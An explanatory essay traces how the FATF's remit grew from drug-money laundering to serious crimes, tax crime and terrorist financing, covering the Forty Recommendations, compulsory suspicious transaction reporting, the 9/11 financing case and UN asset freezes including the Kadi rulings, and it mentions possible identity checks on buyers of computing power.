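# How the Financial Action Task Force Grew from Drug Money to Terrorism, Proliferation and Tax, and What That Implies for Compute Identity Checks

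## What the FATF is and what it was asked to do in 1989

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7, a group of seven large industrial countries, created it in July 1989 as a temporary group to write one report on the laundering of drug money. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards, the FATF Recommendations, although no treaty obliges them to. Many of the questions a bank asks when someone opens an account come from these standards. Some proposals would have companies that sell large-scale computing power ask their customers similar questions, so it helps to know how far the banking rules have moved from their original purpose.

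### One bank customer

Suppose a woman opens a bank account for her café. The bank looks at her passport, checks that the café exists and asks how much cash she expects to pay in. These are know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to identify a customer, verify that identity and find out what the account is for.

Six months later she is depositing €40,000 a week in banknotes from a café with eight tables. A clerk doubts that a café that size could earn so much. Without telling her, the bank files a suspicious transaction report, which is a confidential report to the state about a customer or a payment. The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports, compares them with other records and passes the promising ones to police or prosecutors.

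Say the notes come from her brother's heroin sales. His dealing is the predicate offence, the crime that produced the money. Passing the notes off as café takings is money laundering, which the FATF's *The Forty Recommendations* briefly defines as "the processing of criminal proceeds in order to disguise their illegal origin". Laundering is a separate crime, so a prosecutor can charge the sister even if she had no part in selling the heroin.

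If the notes were instead bribes that her brother took as a customs officer, the bank would see the same deposits. Whether she was laundering money would depend on whether her country's law counted bribery as a predicate offence. Legislators can therefore widen what banks have to look out for by adding a crime to the list of predicate offences, without changing the banking rules.

### Three sentences in a passage on drugs

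The G7 leaders and the President of the European Commission met in Paris in mid-July 1989. Their declaration, the G7's *Paris Economic Summit* (1989), has 56 paragraphs, most of them on growth, debt, trade and the environment. Only paragraphs 52 and 53 deal with drugs. In paragraph 52 the leaders call for a fight against drug trafficking "and the laundering of its proceeds". In paragraph 53 they list eight measures, including help for farmers to replace drug crops, more money for the United Nations' drug programmes and quick ratification of the UN's Vienna Convention on drug trafficking. The last measure, the task force, takes up three sentences. It was a small item at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat* led with the environment, which filled ten of the declaration's 22 pages.

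The leaders asked the group to assess what existing cooperation had done to keep launderers out of banks and other financial institutions, and to "consider additional preventive efforts", including legal changes that would help countries assist one another in court cases. France would call the first meeting, and the report was due by April 1990. The leaders did not ask for a permanent body, standards that other countries should follow, or any check on compliance.

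The sentence that sets the mandate refers to "money laundering" without mentioning drugs, which matters for what came later. Only its place under the heading "Drug Issues" and the paragraph before it tie it to drug money. Read alone, it would cover the proceeds of any crime. Bank supervisors were already taking that wider view, since their Basle Principles on customer identification applied to all criminal proceeds, according to the Commonwealth's account. Still, nobody seems to have doubted in 1989 that the task force was about drugs. Thirty years later, its president described the original target slightly more broadly in a speech quoted by the FATF (2019), as money from drug trafficking "and organized crime networks". The drugs passage does not mention organized crime networks.

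The thinking behind the task force was that no country could follow drug money alone. In the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, the organisation cites a UN estimate of $300 billion in worldwide drug proceeds for 1987 and recalls that some countries had laws against laundering while many did not, so that the money disappeared once it crossed a border. (The same history dates the founding to 14 July; the declaration carries the date 16 July.)

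Sixteen members took part: the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Commission, and Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. According to the FATF (1990), the eight other countries joined because of their expertise and because laundering particularly concerned them. None of the sixteen was a developing country or a major producer of cocaine or heroin.

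### The Forty Recommendations of 1990

The group first met on 18 September 1989 (Zagaris, 1989, *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*). It split into three working groups, which covered the methods and scale of laundering, legal questions, and administrative and financial cooperation. Its report came out on 19 April 1990, and John Major, then Britain's finance minister, welcomed it that day in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

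The report contained a study of how laundering works, a survey of existing laws and treaties, and forty recommendations in three blocks:

- For national law, countries should make the laundering of drug money a crime, give courts the power to confiscate the proceeds and stop bank secrecy from getting in the way.
- For the financial system, banks should refuse anonymous accounts, identify their customers, keep records and look closely at large or unusual transactions. Countries should permit or require them to report suspicions. In 1990, then, a country could follow the recommendations and still leave it to the bank whether to report the café owner.
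- For international cooperation, authorities should exchange information and help one another with investigations, confiscation and extradition.

The recommendations were not law. The FATF's *The 40 Recommendations, published October 2004* (2004) says in its introduction that they are not "a binding international convention" and describes adherence as a political commitment. The FATF revised the text in 1996 and 2003.

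The FATF's original assignment ended when it delivered the report, but its members continued to work together, and in 1991 they began to monitor whether they were following their own recommendations. The first chapter of the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992) covers a "systematic verification" of the forty recommendations, through self-assessment and a new procedure in which members assessed each other. Within three years, a study group had become a body that wrote standards and inspected countries against them, though its work was still limited to money laundering.

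### How the body works

The FATF has no founding treaty. The legal scholar Sara De Vido notes in her commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (Oxford Public International Law, 2015) that it therefore lacks the formal structure of most international organisations. But she thinks it has come to resemble one in practice, with regular meetings, a secretariat and a compliance system that changes national laws.

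The plenary, a meeting of all members held at least three times a year, makes decisions by consensus. A proposal passes without a vote once no member opposes it. The delegates are officials and technical experts. Parliaments become involved later, when a government asks them to turn a recommendation into law. A president from one of the member governments chairs the plenary, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, provides the secretariat at its Paris headquarters.

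The FATF lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, which it suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members. The other participating jurisdictions each belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering or Moneyval, the Council of Europe's committee. These bodies are associate members of the FATF. They endorse its standards, evaluate their own members against them and may attend the plenary, but only full members make its decisions. About 160 jurisdictions are therefore committed to rules on which they have no direct say. Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the June 2026 plenary as individual countries through a guest scheme, according to the FATF (2026).

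The main tool for holding countries to the standards is the mutual evaluation, a peer review by assessors from other governments and international bodies. They assess technical compliance, which is whether the law requires, for example, the café owner's bank to identify her and report its suspicions. They also assess effectiveness, which is whether banks actually do this, whether the reports reach anyone who uses them, and whether prosecutors win cases. The plenary then discusses and adopts the report, reviewers from across the network check it for quality and consistency, and the FATF publishes it. Canada and Türkiye went through the plenary stage in June 2026. In the current round, an evaluated country also receives a roadmap of key actions to complete within three years. A country that does badly may be placed on the grey list, the FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

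### Mandates that leave room to grow

From 1989 until 2019 the FATF worked under fixed terms, with end dates in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2012 and 2020. The mandate that took effect in April 2012 was the most detailed up to then, and three of its clauses are directly relevant to how the remit can widen.

Clause 3(f) tasks the FATF with responding to "significant new threats to the integrity of the financial system". The response has to fit needs identified by the international community, which the clause says can include the UN Security Council, the G20 group of large economies, and "the FATF itself". The FATF can therefore identify the threat that justifies its own response. The drafters gave corruption as an example of a new threat.

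Clause 3(i) allows "any new tasks agreed by its Members", provided that the task falls within the framework of the mandate, the FATF has something particular to add, and it avoids duplicating work done elsewhere. These limits are sensible, but the members who want a new task also decide whether it meets them. Ministers could object, since the FATF answers to them, but De Vido found that, as of 2015, they had never rejected a document the FATF had adopted.

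Under clause 48, the mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so nothing the FATF adds to its remit binds a state in law. This protects governments, but it also removes the main obstacle to expanding the remit. To give a treaty body a new purpose, states would normally have to negotiate and ratify an amendment, often with a vote in parliament. The FATF needs agreement among officials and, for a new mandate, the endorsement of ministers. Approval can involve little formality. The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026) records that member states authorised the Commission to sign the ministers' declaration, as a "non-binding instrument", through a written procedure that opened on 7 April and closed on the morning of 9 April.

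The FATF's lack of a treaty, which goes back to 1989, probably explains more of its expansion than the 2012 clauses do. The FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001, more than ten years before the clauses were written. It added proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, when it revised the Recommendations in February 2012, two months before the new mandate took effect. The clauses seem mostly to have put existing practice in writing.

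In April 2019 ministers gave the FATF a new *Mandate* (2019) with no end date. In the accompanying declaration, they described the FATF as having "evolved from a temporary forum" into a lasting commitment. The FATF (2019) explained that the threats were "enduring concerns". A review considering this kind of change had been under way since 2016, and the FATF (2019) told the G20 that the review aimed to strengthen its institutional basis, governance and legal status.

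Most of the flexible wording stayed in 2019, and some of it became looser. Clause 3(f) now covers "new and emerging threats and risks", which includes dangers that are still developing. The clause on new tasks moved to 3(j) with its conditions intact, and clause 48 did not change. The 2019 statement of objectives names only money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, whereas the 2012 statement ended with the catch-all "other related threats" to the financial system. But the 2019 statement also extends protection beyond the financial system to "the broader economy".

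Under a fixed term, ministers had to decide every few years whether the FATF should continue, though the answer was never in much doubt. Now they meet every two years and review the mandate "as necessary", with no deadline for that decision. In April 2026 they agreed to focus on fraud, according to the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), and set the next meeting for 2028.

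### Four kinds of growth

People who say the FATF's rules have grown may mean any of four things, each of which would affect the café owner's bank differently.

If the rules acquire another purpose, the bank has to look for something new in the same account, such as money on its way to a terrorist group or the proceeds of a crime that the law did not previously count as a predicate offence. The FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024) lists drug trafficking fourth among the crimes that illicit finance supports, after terrorism, corruption and fraud.

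The FATF's standards can extend to more kinds of firm without necessarily taking on a new purpose. In 1989 the G7 leaders wrote only of banks and financial institutions. In 2019 the FATF set new standards for virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, so a company that exchanges them now has to ask the café owner much the same questions as her bank does.

Duties can become heavier for a firm that the rules already cover, as when an optional report becomes compulsory or a payment abroad has to carry more information about the sender. Duties can also become lighter. In June 2026 the plenary amended Recommendation 6, on terrorism sanctions, so that asset freezes do not block humanitarian aid.

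Finally, more countries can adopt the rules. The FATF started with 16 members, and by 2019 its network had grown to 205 jurisdictions. This growth changes nothing at home for a customer in one of the original 16 , but it makes it harder for her to move her account somewhere banks ask fewer questions.

Mission creep, in the strict sense, means using a rule or an institution for purposes beyond its original ones. Extending a rule to many more firms and countries, at much greater cost to them, is not mission creep in this sense if the rule still serves only its original aim.

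## From drug money to all serious crimes, 1990 to 2003

The G7 leaders did not mention drugs in the sentence that gave the FATF its task, but the FATF included them in its first rules in 1990. Over the next thirteen years, it added other predicate offences until drugs were one entry on a long list.

### The wording from 1988 to 2003

The FATF took its definition of laundering from the Vienna Convention, a 1988 United Nations treaty against drug trafficking. Article 3 requires states to punish anyone who knowingly converts, transfers or hides property "derived from any offence or offences established in accordance with subparagraph (a)". Subparagraph (a) covers growing, making, transporting and selling drugs, and organising or financing such work. Only this cross-reference limits the definition to drugs. The rest of the wording would fit any profitable crime, so lawmakers could widen the offence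 by changing only the list of crimes it refers to.

In the 1990 Recommendations, the FATF asked countries to criminalise drug money laundering as the Convention defined it. It also invited them to consider extending the offence to "any other crimes for which there is a link to narcotics" or to serious offences more generally. A country could comply without extending it. Argentina, which joined the FATF only in 2000, still had laundering legislation tied to drug trafficking when the United Nations (1996) surveyed national laws.

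By 1994 slightly more than half of FATF members had a laundering offence that covered serious crimes other than drug offences, according to a FATF review of its members' systems between 1992 and 1999. In its 1996 revision, the FATF recommended that all members do what most already did. Under Recommendation 4 in *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996), each country should extend the drug offence "to one based on serious offences", but can decide for itself which crimes those are.

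That second sentence let a country meet the 1996 standard with a fairly short list of offences of its own choosing. Later summaries tend to overlook this. The Commonwealth's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* describes the 1996 change as an extension to "all crimes", and *FATF*, by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI, describes it as a shift to "all serious predicate offences". Even with this leeway, the last two members to comply, Japan and Singapore, did not pass the necessary laws until the second half of 1999.

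The FATF took away much of this discretion in June 2003. It now asked countries to apply the laundering offence to all serious offences, "with a view to including the widest range of predicate ...". At a minimum, each country had to cover a range of offences within each of twenty "designated categories of offences", though it could still choose which offences. Drug trafficking was one of the twenty, alongside bribery, fraud, murder, product counterfeiting and insider trading. The list also included environmental crime and human trafficking, which the FATF made priorities much later.

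### All crimes, a penalty threshold or a list

Countries have three ways to define predicate offences, and the FATF found members using all of them in the 1990s.

Finland was in the group with the broadest definition, which covered all crimes, or at least all those that a higher court could try. Under an all-crimes rule, when parliament creates a new offence, its proceeds immediately fall under laundering law, without a separate decision on whether banks should look out for them.

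Switzerland treated any crime that carried more than one year in prison as a predicate offence. Austria set its penalty threshold at more than three years and New Zealand at more than five, so a crime with a four-year sentence would have counted in Switzerland and Austria but not in New Zealand. A threshold can also bring in new crimes without any debate about laundering. If legislators try to protect forests by raising the sentence for illegal logging from one year to two, they also make it a predicate offence under a rule like Switzerland's.

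Canada listed 45 crimes, Greece 20 and the United States more than 130. Listing gives parliament the clearest say over each extension, because a list grows only when someone adds to it.

The FATF judged that in most cases the three methods covered broadly similar crimes, so the choice between them usually made little difference. The 2003 Recommendations permit any of them, or a mixture, but limit how high a penalty threshold can be. A country that uses a threshold should include offences with a maximum sentence of more than one year in prison or, if its law sets minimum sentences, offences with a minimum of more than six months. New Zealand's five-year threshold was too high to meet this standard.

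### The case for widening the list

The introduction to the 1996 text gives little explanation. In it, the FATF cites six years of experience and changes in "the money laundering problem". Its review of the 1990s has more on the practical difficulties, which arise mostly because nothing about criminal money shows where it came from.

One difficulty with a drugs-only law is that launderers mix proceeds from different crimes. A gang that sells heroin may also steal cars and smuggle cigarettes, and the takings can end up in one account. A prosecutor then has to work out which part came from heroin. Several members, including Canada, France and Germany, had partly got around this by making it a crime to launder money for a criminal organisation. That offence usually required no proof that the money came from crime, only that it belonged to a member of the organisation.

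Banks have even less to go on, since a deposit of heroin money looks just like a deposit of bribes. Several of the evaluation teams whose work the FATF reviewed therefore wanted banks to report suspicions about at least all serious offences, and preferably about any crime. The FATF thought this advice applied even to countries with a narrower laundering offence, so a country could have solved the banks' problem by widening the reporting duty without widening the offence.

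Under a narrow money laundering offence, a defendant could answer that the money came from some other crime. A longer list of predicate offences weakens that defence but does not always remove it. The FATF named Australia, Finland, Iceland, Portugal and Turkey as countries where prosecutors had to prove the specific crime behind the money, even though Australia and Finland were in the group with the broadest definition of predicate offences. Changing the rules of proof would help in such countries, by letting a court convict once it is sure the money came from crime.

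The FATF also wanted lists broad enough for countries to help one another fully in criminal cases. If one country treats insider trading as a predicate offence and another does not, the second may be unable to help investigate the profits.

These are good practical reasons, and none of them depends on how much harm a particular crime does, which is probably why it was hard to stop adding crimes. Bribes are as hard to tell from smuggling profits as from heroin money, so a government that accepts this reasoning for one crime has little basis for rejecting it for the next.

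### Laundering as an add-on charge

The laundering offence was useful in 1990 because it reached people who handled drug money without touching the drugs, such as the café owner. A serious objection to widening it is that once nearly every profitable crime is a predicate offence, prosecutors can add a laundering charge to ordinary cases of theft or fraud in which nobody laundered money in the everyday sense.

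By 1999 all but five FATF members allowed prosecutors to charge someone with laundering the proceeds of their own crime. Several members also copied very broad treaty wording, which covers the "acquisition, possession or use" of property that a person knows to be criminal proceeds. If the café owner's brother took a bribe and paid it into his own account, he could therefore face one charge for taking the bribe and another for what he did with it, and the second might carry the longer sentence. Maximum penalties for laundering ranged from two years for a standard offence in Sweden to 20 years in Australia and the United States. Some Nordic countries had built their laundering offence on the old crime of receiving stolen goods, which suggests that part of the new offence overlapped with existing law.

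The figures from the 1990s do not show prosecutors routinely adding laundering charges, at least outside the United States. The FATF counted 12 laundering convictions in the United Kingdom in 1999 and 182 in Belgium over the six years from 1994. The United States had 996 in 1999 alone. The FATF described the number of prosecutions as "still very small relative to the underlying predicate offences".

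But low totals also weaken the case for the wide offence, because they mean it was catching few professional launderers. The FATF acknowledged that the statistics were patchy. They do not separate people who laundered for others from people who banked their own proceeds, so they cannot settle the matter.

### Four deposits under four sets of rules

Four customers each pay €30,000 into the same bank. One sold drugs, one is an official who took a bribe, one traded shares on inside information, and one is a builder who did not declare his income to the tax office. Assume the bank correctly suspects where each payment came from, and the country has adopted only the minimum rules the FATF asks for. Would the bank have to file a suspicious transaction report for each payment?

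| Source of the deposit | 1990 | 1996 | 2003 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sales | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribe | No | Depends on the country | Yes | Yes |
| Insider trading | No | Depends on the country | Yes | Yes |
| Undeclared income | No | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Yes, if it is a tax crime |

The 1990 column reflects the fact that a country could still let banks decide whether to report, even though the Task Force was set up to tackle drug money.

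The 1996 column is the hardest to fill in because governments interpreted the reporting rule differently. Under FATF Recommendation 15, banks had to report if they suspected that funds "stem from a criminal activity". Read literally, this would cover a bribe in any country where bribery is a crime. France limited the duty to suspicions linked to drug trafficking or organised crime, but the FATF still counted it among the members with mandatory reporting. A French bank that saw no sign of organised crime would not have had to report the official or the share trader.

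By 2003 both bribery and insider trading were designated categories, and the FATF had tied the reporting duty to the predicate offences that every country had to recognise. Tax crime was not among them, so whether the builder's bank had to report him depended on national law. In the 1990s Belgium, Italy and New Zealand treated some tax offences as predicates, and in Britain serious non-payment could count as fraud, but in many other member countries tax fraud was not a predicate offence. The FATF added tax crimes to the designated categories in 2012, which brought the builder's case under the reporting duty if he had committed a crime and not just filed a late or mistaken return.

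### Why compulsory reporting magnified the change

In 1996 the FATF called for banks to be required, rather than merely permitted, to report their suspicions. This decision was separate from the widening of the predicate offences, but the two together had a much larger effect than either would have had alone.

By widening the offence and making reporting compulsory, the FATF asked governments to make banks report their own customers over a whole range of crimes, most of which had nothing to do with the problem the G7 had raised in 1989. Without compulsory reporting, the wider offence would have given prosecutors new charges, but banks could still have decided for themselves whether to involve the state. They would have had to report only suspicions about drug money if the offence had stayed narrow.

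Other parts of the 1996 text gave banks more reason to report in doubtful cases. Under Recommendation 16, a bank that reports in good faith should be safe from legal action for breaching confidentiality, even if it did not know what the crime was and "regardless of whether illegal activity actually occurred". Recommendation 17 bars the bank from warning the customer. Where a country also punishes failure to report, a bank risks much more by staying silent than by filing a report. The FATF favoured such penalties, partly because it expected them to produce more reports.

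By the end of 1999 every member except Canada had made reporting mandatory for banks and most other financial institutions. Between 1996 and 1998 the annual number of reports rose from 4,480 to 8,754 in Belgium and from 378 to 1,202 in Ireland, but fell from 16,125 to 14,129 in Britain. The increases were not all due to the 1996 revision, because many of the reporting systems were new and banks were still learning to use them.

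Comparing Britain and France gives a better idea of how much the scope of the rules might matter. Britain, in the group with the broadest laundering offence, averaged 14,801 reports a year, while France, which had a narrower reporting duty, averaged 1,115. Britain's banking system was only about three times as large by the FATF's rough measure of the money in each, so size alone does not explain the thirteenfold gap. Different banking habits and guidance could explain some of it, but the narrower French duty very likely explains some as well.

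In the Netherlands, banks instead reported transactions that were merely unusual, and the financial intelligence unit decided which were suspicious. In 1998 it received 24,463 reports and classed 3,995 of them, about one in six, as suspicious. Few reports in any country seem to have led to a laundering conviction. Britain had 26 such convictions that year, against more than 14,000 reports. That comparison understates the reports' value, since police can also use them to investigate the underlying crime or trace assets, and cases often take years. Still, the great majority of those reports cannot have led to a laundering conviction, and under rules like Recommendation 17, banks could not tell their customers about them.

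## The 2001 recommendations on terrorist financing

In October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the FATF took on a second purpose, countering terrorist financing. This means providing or collecting funds for terrorist acts, organisations or individuals. The crimes that the FATF had added to its rules in the 1990s generated money, as drug dealing does. Terrorist financing does not have to start with a crime, because the funds may come from wages, savings or a charity collection.

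### From the attacks to the plenary

The UN had already adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism in December 1999, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. On 28 September 2001 the Security Council passed Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every member state without waiting for ratification. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting ran from 10.50 to 10.53 at night, so members must have settled the text beforehand.

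Under Resolution 1373, every state had to make it a crime to provide or collect funds with the intention, or in the knowledge, that they would pay for terrorist acts. This offence is close to the one in the 1999 Convention, so the Council in effect extended it to states that had never ratified the Convention. States also had to freeze the assets of people who commit or help with terrorist acts, forbid anyone on their territory to make money or financial services available to them, and report to a new committee within 90 days. The Council did not define a terrorist act, so governments had to write their own definitions, and some later adopted ones broad enough to cover journalists and opponents.

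In an early October statement carried by the US State Department's International Information Programs, the G7's finance ministers promised to ratify the Convention and asked the FATF to issue special recommendations at an emergency meeting in Washington. In its notice of the meeting, reproduced in BFSB's *FATF meets in emergency session on terrorism* (2001), the FATF called terrorist financing "a natural complement" to its work on money laundering.

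Delegates met on 29 and 30 October and agreed on eight Special Recommendations. In a news release reprinted in International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), the FATF announced that it had "expanded its mission beyond money laundering". Members were to assess themselves by the end of the year and comply by June 2002. After that, the FATF would start identifying member and non-member countries with inadequate measures and discuss possible countermeasures.

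The FATF added terrorist financing to its purposes in two days in 2001, while investigators were still working out how the hijackers had paid for the September 11 attacks. It had earlier taken six years to recommend that all its members extend the laundering offence beyond drugs.

### The eight recommendations, and a ninth

The FATF added the ninth recommendation in 2004, to deal with cash that people carry across borders.

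| Special Recommendation | What countries should do | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ratify the 1999 Convention and carry out the UN resolutions, particularly 1373 | A link to UN counter-terrorism law |
| II | Make it a crime to finance terrorism, terrorist acts or terrorist organisations, and treat this as a predicate offence | A new crime |
| III | Freeze terrorists' assets without delay, and be able to seize and confiscate them | Freezing under the UN's terrorism resolutions |
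| IV | Require banks and other covered firms to report suspected links to terrorism | Another reason to file a report |
| V | Help other countries' investigations and deny suspects a safe haven | Existing cooperation, extended to terrorism |
| VI | License or register money-transfer services, including informal ones, and apply the banking rules to them | More kinds of firm |
| VII | Make wire transfers carry the sender's name, address and account number, and look closely at those that do not | A heavier duty on payments |
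| VIII | Review the laws on organisations open to abuse, particularly non-profits | A sector outside finance |
| IX (2004) | Detect cash and similar instruments crossing the border, through a declaration or disclosure system | Controls on travellers |

Several of these measures would have been just as useful against drug money. A sender's name on a wire transfer helps an investigator whatever the money is for, and traffickers carry cash too. The attacks gave governments a reason to tighten the laundering rules as well as to target terrorist financing. In 2012 the FATF merged the nine special recommendations into its main Recommendations, where the terrorist financing offence became Recommendation 5 and the asset freeze became Recommendation 6.

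### Honest money for a criminal purpose

Suppose the café owner from the first section runs an honest business and sends €300 of her takings each month to a cousin abroad. If the cousin spends the money on bomb parts and she knows, she is financing terrorism. If he spent it on rent instead, her bank would see the same small, regular payment, which fits what it knows about her.

A bank checking for laundering looks for signs of a crime that has already happened. The notes from the brother's heroin sales stood out because a café with eight tables could not have earned them. With terrorist financing, the bank has to guess how someone will use money that may come from an ordinary source. Malaysia's representative told the Security Council in 2019 that most terrorist funding in the country came from legitimate sources, such as income, savings, social security withdrawals and family support, according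 to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution* (2019).

Terrorist financing can also involve very small sums. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a report by staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks, estimates that the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000. The staff point out that laundering has to involve large transactions, so a bank looking for it can safely ignore much of its business below certain amounts, but the bank has no such cut-off for terrorist financing.

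In *Tackling terrorism financing*, McDonell (2012), the FATF's executive secretary, told a UN committee that the FATF used the same tools against terrorist financing as against money laundering because terrorists and other criminals generally move money in the same ways. The argument has some merit, since both groups use wire transfers, cash and front organisations, but ordinary customers use wire transfers and cash too. Banks catch launderers when the money does not fit the customer, and that clue is often missing when the money comes from a legal source.

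### Could a bank have spotted the hijackers?

The financing of the 2001 attacks is unusually well documented. *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, estimates that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. Al-Qaeda provided nearly all of the money, but investigators never established where al-Qaeda got it. A small part seems to have come from the salary that the United Arab Emirates' armed forces paid one hijacker, Marwan al Shehhi.

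Identity checks would not have stopped the September 11 hijackers, who opened bank accounts in their own names with passports and other documents. They used the accounts much as any foreign student might, making an occasional large deposit followed by many small withdrawals. The 9/11 Commission's staff found only one irregularity at a bank. A Florida branch refused to cash a $2,180 cheque, partly because the hijacker Marwan al-Shehhi's documents showed different addresses, and the bank circulated a routine internal fraud warning. No financial institution filed a suspicious transaction report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and the staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have.

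Nobody queried the largest single payment, a transfer of $70,000 from Dubai in September 2000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was annoyed because he thought the amount would alert the security services. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who sent it, was less worried because he worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and knew that such companies often sent sums of that size.

Nor is it likely that the new recommendations would have exposed the plot if they had been in force:

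- The rules for informal money-transfer networks (VI) would have made no difference, because investigators found no sign that the hijackers had used any to move money to the United States.
- The rule on sender information (VII) might have been a nuisance to Ali. One exchange house copied his work ID, after which he switched to another that asked for none and mostly used aliases. But his real name would probably have meant nothing to an American bank clerk.
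- As for cash (IX), Zacarias Moussaoui, another al-Qaeda recruit, declared $35,000 to US customs when he landed in February 2001 and paid $32,000 into an Oklahoma bank three days later. Some of the hijackers declared their money as well.

Bank records would have been much more useful if the authorities had known whom to look for. The US government already had grounds to suspect that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, belonged to al-Qaeda and were in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. Hazmi bought tickets for the hijacked flight with his debit card on 27 August. The FBI could have used the records to find the pair, and then used shared addresses to find others on the same flight. The 9/11 Commission staff caution that nobody can know where such an investigation would have gone, and that before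 the attacks an agent would probably not have thought to search that way.

After 2001 the United States built a system for this kind of search. The Treasury can send a name to thousands of financial institutions, which must report any match within two weeks, or sooner in an emergency. In one terrorism case, investigators had found two accounts by ordinary methods, and the new system found 19 more. The system depends on banks knowing their customers' real names, so identity checks matter, but the government decides which names are suspicious.

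Attempts to have banks identify terrorist customers themselves have gone badly. The FBI drew up a profile from the hijackers' accounts, whose holders had arrived at banks in groups, called themselves students and spent heavily on flight schools. That profile might catch an exact copy of the plot. A group of large New York banks spent two years working with investigators on a more general profile and concluded that it could not be done. The commission's staff feared that banks without a workable profile would fall back on religion or nationality, which would be unfair to many customers and find hardly any terrorists.

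The best argument for having banks watch for terrorist financing anyway is deterrence. Monitoring makes open fundraising risky, so supporters have to raise and move money in secret, which is slower and more dangerous for them. The staff thought this effect was significant but admitted that nobody could measure it.

Payment methods have changed a good deal since 2001. The FATF issued a *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* in 2025, and in June 2026 it approved a follow-up on social media, messaging apps and streaming platforms. The FATF found in the follow-up that most jurisdictions were failing to cover the risks from platforms with built-in payments. If governments act on this, the duties will spread to another kind of firm, which will probably know no better than a bank what its users intend.

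### Freezing money before anyone has a hearing

If a government already has a name, it can freeze the person's assets. A freeze leaves the money in the owner's name but stops anyone from using it, and no court has to convict the owner first. The FATF asks countries to freeze assets "without delay", which ideally means within hours of a UN listing.

The hijackers' leftover money shows why accounts need to be frozen quickly. On 11 September their paymaster in Dubai, Mustafa al Hawsawi, moved $41,000 onto a Visa card and left for Karachi. Two days later Khalid Sheikh Mohammed used a linked card to withdraw about $900 from cash machines there. The Emirates froze the account before anyone could withdraw the remaining $40,000 or so.

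Banks work from two kinds of list. The UN list dates from Resolution 1267 of 1999. A Security Council committee decides whom to put on it, and every state must then freeze that person's assets. Resolution 1373 did not name anyone, so governments draw up national lists to carry it out. In 2002, for example, the United States designated the Benevolence International Foundation, an Illinois charity that had received more than $15 million in donations over about five years, as a supporter of terrorism. The commission's staff later called it an open question whether the charity had ever funded al-Qaeda.

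The best-known challenge to the UN list came from Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia. The UN committee listed him on 19 October 2001, ten days before the FATF's emergency meeting, and the European Community then froze his assets. Kadi sued, but in 2005 the Community's lower court held that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because member states had to obey the Security Council.

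The Court of Justice of the European Communities overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008, as its *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains. The judges held that the European regulation putting the UN's decision into effect had to respect fundamental rights like any other Community law, but they claimed no power over the decision itself. They accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, so nobody had to warn Kadi or hear him beforehand. But the authorities had never told him the evidence against him, even years afterwards, so he could not defend himself. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the Council, which represents the member governments, could fix this.

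The European authorities then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him and kept him on their list. He sued again and won. In July 2013 the court ruled that the EU could not impose the measures on him without evidence of his involvement in terrorism, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013). The UN had removed him from its own list in 2012, after eleven years.

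In December 2009, after the first Kadi judgment, the UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. The Ombudsperson gathers information, hears from the person concerned and sends a report to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee opposes it or a member refers it to the Security Council. By September 2024, 102 cases had reached a decision, and 71 of them had ended in removal, according to the United Nations (2024).

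This high success rate does not prove that 71 listings were wrong from the start. People with good cases are more likely to apply, and some may have cut their ties with a group after the committee listed them. But the rate does suggest that many people's assets would have stayed frozen for longer without the review. Even so, the European judges held in 2013 that the Ombudsperson did not provide effective judicial protection. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that, for the judges, such protection includes a court declaration that an annulled measure never existed, which the Ombudsperson cannot give.

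The office's current mandate runs until June 2027 and covers only the UN list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Someone on a national list has to rely on that country's courts.

### Support without a link to an attack

The Security Council had required states in Resolution 1373 to punish people who fund terrorist acts. A month later, the FATF asked countries to criminalise the financing of terrorist organisations as well. The difference matters if the café owner sends €200 to a man she knows belongs to a terrorist group, so that he can buy food. Under a law that covers only terrorist acts, a prosecutor has to show that she meant the money to help pay for an attack, or knew that it would. Under a law that follows what is now Recommendation 5, the prosecutor only has to show that she knowingly sent money to a member of the group.

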